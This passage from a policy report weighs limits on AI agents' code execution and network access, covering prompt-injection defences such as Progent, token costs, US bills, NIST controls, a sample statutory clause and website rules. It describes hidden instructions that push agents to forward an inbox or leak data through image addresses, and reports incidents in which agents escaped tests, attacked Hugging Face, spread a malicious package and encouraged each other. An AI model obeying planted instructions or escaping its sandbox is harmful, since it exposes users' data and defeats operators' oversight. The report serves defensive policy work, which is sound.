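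These drawbacks would matter little to a bank protecting large payments. The limits are a more serious problem for work that an agent can't plan in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan. A typical task is to pay the bill in a named file, where the steps are obvious from the request. A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its first plan.

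The researchers wrote 60 longer tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Each requires the agent to adapt and contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. CaMeL's task completion rate dropped severely. Li and colleagues compared nine defences using GPT-4o and considered none fit for real use, because each either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. A newer model might write better plans, but it still couldn't account for instructions in a message it hadn't read.

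*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes a more flexible approach, with permissions that change during the task. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that e-mail. The list asks it to summarize recent messages and post the summary on Slack, a chat service. A language model then proposes new permissions to read mail and post to Slack, and a solver, a program that checks logical rules, determines whether the proposal gives the agent any new power. This one does, so it needs approval. A proposal that only removes powers takes effect immediately.

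One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but no rule permits it to send e-mail, so Progent blocks the call and the agent then posts its summary.

Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, software approved every request for more permissions, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the requests on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes to permissions needed approval, which should help with approval fatigue.

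But Li and colleagues found that Progent, too, sharply reduced the useful work agents completed. Their tasks offer the agent 33 tools on average, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo, and they think the language model struggles to write accurate permissions for so many. An office agent connected to a company's mail, calendar, files and accounts could easily have more than 33 tools.

### What an agent loses without code

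Every task in Terminal-Bench consists of running commands, so a complete ban on execution would reduce the success rate from about 74% to zero. The model could still draft commands for a programmer to run, but the agents in the test usually needed many attempts, and the programmer would have to run each one and report the result.

The nearest thing to a direct measurement for work that doesn't obviously involve programming is an old study, *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024). Wang, Chen and colleagues gave 17 models the same tools and varied how the models called them. A model either wrote Python that used the tools or made one call at a time, in plain text or in JSON, a common format for structured data. The 82 tasks included planning trips and processing financial information, and a model had at most ten turns for each.

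A preview version of GPT-4 from late 2023 solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with plain text and 52.4% with JSON. With Python, it also needed about two fewer turns on average. Python was best for 12 of the 17 models, but several of the weaker ones failed nearly everything in every format, and one of Anthropic's early models did better with JSON. All 17 models are now obsolete, so the gap could be quite different today.

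Being able to write code still helps an agent with repetitive work. To compare 300 invoices with their orders, the invoice agent with five fixed tools would have to call `compare_amounts` 300 times and keep track of the results. An agent with Python could write a loop that does all the comparisons and prints any mismatches. When Wang and colleagues tested single tool calls, where a loop doesn't help, Python's advantage was much smaller. A restricted language with loops and variables but no access to files or connections might therefore keep much of the benefit.

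The same difference affects cost, because a model normally has to read the result of every call. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive into a sales database. The transcript passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens. If the model writes a short program instead, the text goes straight from one service to the other. Anthropic says one job drops from 150,000 tokens to 2,000 when the model can open tool descriptions as files from code and load only the ones it needs. That 98.7% saving comes from a worked example, and few real jobs are likely to match it.

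Anthropic reports a smaller saving in *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*. Calling tools from code cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose a little, from 25.6% to 28.5% on one set of questions and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another. The company expects little benefit when the agent makes a single call or needs to think about everything the tools return.

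A developer can get some of these savings without letting the agent run code. Anthropic also offers a fixed tool that searches a catalogue of tools and loads only the descriptions the model needs. The tool cut token use by 85% in Anthropic's example and raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% in the company's tests with large tool collections. A company that bans interpreters as too risky could still use this tool, but its agent would have to read every invoice line itself.

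Banning code can also weaken privacy. When a program moves customers' phone numbers from a spreadsheet to a database, the numbers don't have to enter the model's context. With separate tool calls, they all do, along with any instructions an attacker has hidden among them. Anthropic acknowledges that running code requires a sandbox, resource limits and monitoring that direct tool calls don't need. The choice therefore depends partly on whether the company deploying the agent can run a sandbox well.

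### Which jobs need which access

How much useful work a limit prevents depends mostly on the job. Many jobs require neither running code nor using the internet, so a company can impose both limits on them and lose almost nothing.

| Access the job needs | Examples | What a stricter limit would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Summarising a document the user supplies; sorting e-mails into fixed categories; matching invoices to printed order numbers | No stricter limit of either kind is possible |
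| Code only | Analysing a spreadsheet; drawing charts; matching invoices without order numbers; editing a program whose libraries are already installed | Without code, slow and error-prone work on large files, and no operations that the developer didn't foresee |
| Listed addresses | Fetching a forecast; commenting on a GitLab issue; booking a meeting room | Without a network, the job itself |
| Listed addresses and code | Fixing a bug that needs a new library; building software from public packages | Without the network, any job with a missing part; without code, nearly all of the work |
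| The open web | Finding scientific papers; comparing shops; checking a claim in the news | With an allowlist, every source that nobody thought to list |

The second row is probably larger than it looks. Judging by their reference solutions, more than half of the Terminal-Bench tasks belong there, even though people tend to think coding agents need the internet. The network limit barely hinders these jobs, and a sandbox with no connection makes the code much less dangerous.

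Jobs in the last row rarely need code, and many involve only reading, for which a search tool or a store of saved pages may be enough. Jobs that also involve logging in and buying things are harder to restrict, because the agent has to act on instructions from websites, and defences against prompt injection are meant to make it ignore such instructions.

Classifying jobs is safer than classifying products, because one product may do work from every row. An assistant given open web access because it sometimes looks for scientific papers will still have that access while it sorts e-mails. Separate settings for each job avoid this but require some administration.

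Some tasks turn out to need more access than they were given at the start. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise one GitLab issue, finds that it depends on another, and decides to read both. Reading the second issue is useful, but a permission that covered only the first would prevent it. The system could restart the agent with wider permissions and an empty memory, which is secure but loses what the agent has learned. It could also widen the permissions and keep the memory, but by then the agent may have read an attacker's text. Restarting a summary takes only a few seconds, but if the agent has already spent three hours on a repair, it would make more sense to have a person approve the one extra page.

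## Putting the limits into law, contracts and website terms

A company that limits each agent's access to what its job requires can loosen those limits the next day. A limit binds the company only if someone else can enforce it, such as a government, a customer with a contract, or the owner of a website the agent visits.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed four prominent bills on AI agents or on dangerous AI in general, but none had become law. Judging by the published drafts and summaries, none would forbid an AI system from running code it writes or contacting any internet address it chooses.

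### Four bills in Congress

| Bill | Main requirement | Limit on running code or on network access | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies must be able to stop their systems | None in advance, though officials might restrict a capability after an incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | A federal agency writes standards for finding and controlling agents | None, though the standards would cover how to deny an agent access | Introduced in the House on September 9 |
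| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nobody may build AI above a certain level of capability | None in the sponsors' summary | Announced on September 3, before the full text was out |
| AI AGENT Act | Large online platforms must admit their users' agents | None, and it would widen agents' access | In the Senate Commerce Committee |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a draft from ten days earlier, would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop it. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users, suspend risky accounts and shut the whole system down. They would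 also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action. A company that ignored the order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, 25 days at the maximum fine would equal a year's revenue from the system.

The nearest thing to a code or network limit is "disabling or restricting a capability", one of the milder measures that the department would have to consider when it wrote its rules. An official could reasonably read that to include switching off a code interpreter or a web tool, but only once there was evidence of a credible risk.

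The bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. A lawyer could argue that agents on another company's servers had left the test, since the draft defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the draft doesn't define "structured testing", and Anthropic's four breaches all came from exercises too. The exclusion was in the draft of July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so it may be out of date. Legislators could fix the exclusion by counting any harm to outsiders, wherever it started.

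The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, comes closer to dealing with access. It would give the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write guidance on AI agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), the guidance would explain how to keep an inventory of agents, verify who built them, watch them for prompt injection and data theft, and allow, deny or revoke their access at any time.

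An organisation could follow all of this and still give every agent unrestricted internet access, as long as it could revoke that access. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though federal contractors would be under pressure to meet them. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security products and would presumably gain from a rule that made customers look for agents on their networks. An inventory is still useful, because a company can't limit agents it doesn't know it has.

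Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead ban AI systems based on their capabilities. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. All advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

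A ban on superintelligent AI is separate from a limit on running code or using the network. It would outlaw a superintelligent model even in a sandbox with no connections, while a weaker model with Python, administrator rights and open internet access would stay legal unless the new agency decided otherwise. When the sponsors announced the bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that it was hard to judge how much support the bill had because the full text was not yet public.

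None of the bills has an easy route into law. Lieu wants Congress to pass his before the session ends in early January 2027, when any unfinished bill lapses. The annual defence bill is the obvious place to attach last-minute measures. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the defence bill is set to include three measures on selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but mentions none on agents.

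The next Congress may be more receptive, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Lieu will join the House leadership. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain, because the president is from the other party. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster. But another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state law requiring sandboxes might survive that, but it would be hard to enforce if the state could not also require audits.

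### A duty to stop and a limit on action

A limit on what a system may do applies from the start, while a duty to be able to stop it helps only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. Claude's malicious package had run on 15 outside systems within about an hour, and in September OpenAI took more than two hours to end a run it had already flagged. A kill switch would have had to work much faster than that to prevent the harm.

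A developer can also meet one of the two duties while failing the other. The Kill Switch Act would permit an agent with administrator rights and an open internet connection if its maker could turn it off, but would prohibit an agent with no reliable off switch even if it ran in a sealed container and could hardly harm outsiders. Still, a duty to stop has the advantage of covering harms nobody foresaw, including harm done through a permitted tool.

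The European Union's AI Act, already law, mostly takes the same approach. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring, Article 14 calls for people to be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 15 calls for cybersecurity suited to the risks, which may lead a company to use a sandbox. Neither article mentions running code or making outbound connections, and the Act's list of banned practices covers uses such as social scoring. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it can't make either limit binding.

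### Wording that an inspector can check

Legislators who want a real limit could borrow wording from NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that already applies to the US government's own computer systems. Its control on boundary protection, SC-7, calls for an organisation to monitor and control communications at the system's edge and to connect to outside networks only through interfaces it manages. A stricter optional addition, SC-7(5), calls for the system to refuse network traffic by default and allow it by exception. An inspector can check this by sending a request to an address that isn't on the list of exceptions. Another addition, SC-7(10), covers exfiltration and includes regular tests of whether data can get out.

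AC-6, the control on least privilege, permits only the access that users need for their assigned tasks. It also covers "processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase that fits AI agents fairly well. Compliance is harder to check than for SC-7(5) because an inspector has to judge what access a task needs, and has nothing to compare the permissions with if nobody has written the task down.

Neither control forbids an agent from running its own programs. The closest control in the catalogue is CM-7(5), which lets a system run only software on an approved list. Applied strictly, it would rule out any program an agent had just written. But if the list includes Python, an agent can run any Python code it writes, so the rule would have to address interpreters separately.

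Many of the controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to test. This lets one catalogue serve both a weather office and a weapons laboratory, but it also lets a careless organisation choose weak values. Legislators could set the important values in law.

### A sample clause and three systems

A statute or contract could express these ideas with the following clause. The "operator" is whoever controls the runtime and so decides which of the model's tool calls go ahead.

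> (a) The operator must run any program that an AI system has written or downloaded only in an isolated environment whose limits the system cannot change. The environment must contain no credentials and no data beyond what the task needs. (b) The operator must block all outbound connections by the system, its programs and its tools, except to destinations on a written list. For each destination, the list must state the task, the permitted actions and the date permission ends. (c) Before first use, and after any change to the model, the tools or the list, the operator must try to access a forbidden file and make a forbidden connection from every machine the system can reach. The operator must keep the results for two years and show them to the regulator on request.

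Paragraph (a) restricts running code and paragraph (b) restricts network access, so legislators could adopt either without the other. Paragraph (c) is the minimum an inspector would need, which is much less than a full audit.

| System | Code, under (a) | Network, under (b) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot without tools | It runs nothing | It makes no connections itself, but the app may load images from addresses in its answers | Passes, perhaps too easily |
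| The agent that fixes the weather app | It runs Python in a sandbox that holds no keys | It needs five listed addresses | Passes |
| A shopping agent that buys from any shop | It has no interpreter | It needs shops that nobody has listed | Fails |

Hidden instructions could still make the chatbot leak private details by putting them in an image address, which the user's browser would fetch. The draft leaves this gap because the browser is arguably not one of the system's tools. Paragraph (b) should therefore also cover any software that displays the system's output.

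The coding agent satisfies the clause because its list of allowed domains is short. But an operator could also satisfy it with a list as broad as the "Trusted" setting of Claude Code on the web, by writing a task and an end date beside each domain. The clause needs another sentence to prevent this. It could ban entries that cover addresses where strangers can rent space or post files, unless the proxy confines the agent to the operator's own account.

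The shopping agent is the hardest to accommodate. Its user wants the best price on a kettle, which may be at an obscure shop that isn't on the list. The operator could use a search service to find offers and let the agent connect only to listed shops. If the best offer came from an unlisted shop, the user could add that shop for a single order. People tend to read requests this rare and important before approving them. The clause would still forbid an agent that buys from any shop without asking, and some customers would miss having one.

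A list of permitted destinations also won't stop an agent from buying the wrong thing. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. Any sensible list would include the hotel's site. The operator could add a spending limit to the permitted actions, but would need one even if the agent never used the open internet.

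### What banks impose on their own agents

Some companies have tightened their own limits without waiting for Congress. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several large and mid-sized banks changed their rules after the attack on Hugging Face. The banks are separating agents from critical systems, restricting the agents' credentials, keeping test environments apart from the systems used for daily business, and limiting how long an agent can run and how much work it can do.

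The banks keep passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, so that an agent can't alter the evidence of what it did. They are studying how to detect an agent that has started using an employee's credentials. They are also testing backup processes for jobs such as loan processing and fraud detection, so that this work can continue if they use a kill switch to shut down the agents.

Most of these measures limit access, and much of the list would fit under SC-7 or AC-6. Nothing in the report suggests that the banks forbid their agents from running code. They are reviewing kill switches that would disconnect an agent and identify any processes it had created, which suggests that some agents can start programs. The account comes from unnamed sources and doesn't specify which bank does what, so outsiders can't tell how strict the limits are.

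A bank can impose similar rules on its suppliers by contract. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to require terms on security, logging, incident notification and liability from anyone who supplies them with agents. The sample clause would work in such a contract if the bank replaced the regulator in paragraph (c). A contract can be in force within weeks, and a paying customer has leverage to demand the probe results. But a company attacked by somebody else's agent, as Hugging Face was, would usually gain no rights from the contract.

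### Websites that refuse agents

The owner of a website can limit agents from the other end of the connection. The rules vary a lot from one company to the next:

- eBay's user agreement bars agents that buy on a user's behalf unless eBay has given permission.
- United Airlines prohibits third-party agents from booking flights, and says automated bookings could break federal aviation rules.
- Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, though it is reportedly considering a change of mind.
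- Walmart plans to admit Muse on conditions it has set.
- Target accepts agents, but its terms treat whatever an agent buys as authorised by the shopper.

The trade publication Digiday reports the positions of United and Target. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Walmart's checks that visitors are human have stopped Muse, even though Walmart wants it there, and that the property site Zillow admits its defences sometimes block agents it permits. Many sites may refuse agents without having decided to, because since September 15 new sites that use Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, have blocked agents by default on pages with advertisements.

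Website rules have a practical advantage over runtime limits because a site can refuse an agent without seeing its developer's software. They are much weaker against an agent that doesn't identify itself, and weaker still against one that is already breaking in. Sites also have commercial reasons for setting these rules. Amazon keeps rival agents out of its shop but offers its own feature that buys from other brands' sites.

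The main legal test is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for its users. Amazon argues that Comet violates its access rules and endangers customers' data. Perplexity replies that the users authorised it. The case depends largely on whose permission counts, the user's or the site's. In August 2026 a federal appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that applies while a case continues) against Perplexity. That leaves the underlying question open, so a site that relies on its terms alone can't yet be sure a court will back it.

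US Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would settle much of this in the users' favour. It would give users of any platform with more than 50 million US customers the right to appoint an agent and have it admitted on the same terms as themselves. The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. A platform could turn away unregistered agents and set security standards, but it would have to report each refusal under those standards, and the provider could appeal.

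Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner makes a first foray into agentic AI regulation* gives the hopeful case for such a right, that independent agents could find people better deals and counter the power of large platforms. The right would also limit site owners' ability to act as a safeguard. The draft covers personal finance, so a large bank might have to admit agents that it now considers too risky, provided they met its security standards. Comet might not benefit, however. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill as introduced doesn't deal with agents that control a user's browser and act as the user, and the bill assumes that agents will use a separate access channel.

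### Downloaded models and foreign developers

A law can set duties for the operator of an openly released model as easily as for any other operator. For example, a bank that runs a downloaded model on its own servers controls the runtime and could comply with the sample clause. The model's publisher can't comply, because it doesn't know who is running the model or with what tools.

The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that operate a system and sell access to it, so a developer that only published a model for download would probably fall outside it. That is sensible, since nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers, but it leaves no one with a duty over those copies. When the department updated the bill's definitions each year, it would have to consider how developers release their models, and it might widen the definitions.

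Sanders and Casar's definition could cover the model's publisher, because it includes systems that others could easily modify to become superintelligent. The publisher might then be guilty of a crime because of changes a stranger could make to the model. Warner's draft counts a person who runs an agent for their own use as a provider. Somebody who set up a downloaded model to do their shopping would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a large platform's agent interface. Most of these people would probably never hear of the rule, but the platform could block their agents.

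Developers abroad pose a similar but larger problem. The Kill Switch Act would let the department investigate outside the United States "consistent with applicable law", which gives it no power to enter a data centre in another country. A government has more influence over foreign companies that want to sell to it, because it can require a sandbox in the contract. Export controls on chips can slow the training of large models, but they don't affect what a running agent does, and a small agent may not need restricted chips.

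Lawler argues against a pause because of foreign competition. If the United States slows down and others don't, he says in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), "We get someone else's AI." This is a serious objection to the Sanders and Casar bill, which would try to address it through international agreements, coordination with allies and policies such as export controls. It is much weaker against a sandbox rule, because a bank's sandbox protects its payroll whether or not a bank in another country has one, and the rule wouldn't stop anybody from building a better model.

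### Agents that call other agents

An agent that can't run code may be able to ask another agent to run it. If a shopping agent may contact a price-comparison agent that has an interpreter and an open internet connection, the shopping agent effectively has both too. The agent that escaped OpenAI's offline web in September did something like this when it sent its questions to an outside chatbot.

Warner's draft has the most specific rule on the subject. An agent may pass its user's authority to another agent only if the user has expressly agreed to that particular transfer and can revoke it. The second agent then takes on all the duties of the first. Site terms and consent forms can't waive these requirements. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers several agents run by the same company, which matters because the agents that encouraged each other to attack Hugging Face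 were all OpenAI's.

The sample clause could deal with this by treating every other agent as a destination. The operator would have to list each one and state what it may do, and any connections it made would count as connections made by the operator's own agent. Operators would find this tiresome, so many would probably connect their agents to fewer others.

Who pays when an agent exceeds its authority currently depends on who wrote the terms. Target holds the shopper responsible. JPMorgan's finance chief has warned that customers who give an agent their passwords could be responsible for what it does. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill doesn't divide the losses among users, sellers, platforms and providers, even when a prompt injection has tricked the agent.

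Responsibility should rest with whoever controls the system. The operator can inspect the runtime, change the sandbox and read the proxy's log, but the shopper can't, so making the shopper pay does nothing to improve any of them. Where the model's provider runs the tools on its own servers, the provider is the operator for those tools and should answer for them. A user who knowingly approved a purchase should pay for it, but that approval shouldn't extend to everything else the agent did.

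### Tiered duties or a flat prohibition

Tsipursky proposes rules that grow stricter as an agent is given more authority, which would leave most ordinary uses alone. The sample clause already works this way to some extent, since the operator of a chatbot without tools has to prove almost nothing. In Common Dreams, Tsipursky adds that clear tiers would help managers see which projects can go ahead quickly. He would also require companies to report serious incidents within a fixed time, with enough evidence for investigators to reconstruct the agent's permissions and the safeguards that failed. Legislators could use these reports to judge whether they had put the tiers in the right places.

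The case for a flat prohibition rests on distrust of the people who would apply the tiers. Companies have a reason to describe an agent as less powerful than it is, and some tiers depend on good sandboxing, which has failed repeatedly. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, argues that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all promised to stop if their systems became unsafe, and that none has taken meaningful steps to keep its word. This is too harsh on OpenAI, which had announced a two-week pause in some of its training a fortnight earlier. But OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, and a flat rule would take that decision away.

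A complete ban on AI systems running code they write would be simple to state, but legislators are unlikely to pass one because it would end the use of coding agents. A narrower ban would be far less disruptive. It could prohibit letting an agent run its own code on a machine that has both live credentials and unrestricted internet access. An inspector could check each condition with a few commands, and an operator could comply by removing the credentials or restricting the connection. Tiered duties could cover setups that meet only some of these conditions.
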